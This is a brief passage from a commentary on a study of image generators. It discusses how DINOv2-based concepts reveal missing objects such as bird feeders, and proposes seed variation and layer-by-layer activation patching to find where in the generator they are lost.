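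These concepts describe the pictures, since they come from DINOv2 and not from the generators' own activations. The study can therefore show that bird feeders are missing, but not where in the generator they were lost. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that sometimes the caption is vague or wrong and the generator isn't at fault. Researchers could check this by asking for a bird feeder by name with many different seeds. If it appeared for only some seeds, they could copy activations from a successful run into a failed one, layer by layer, and see when the bird feeder comes back. That would be evidence about which part of the generator is responsible.
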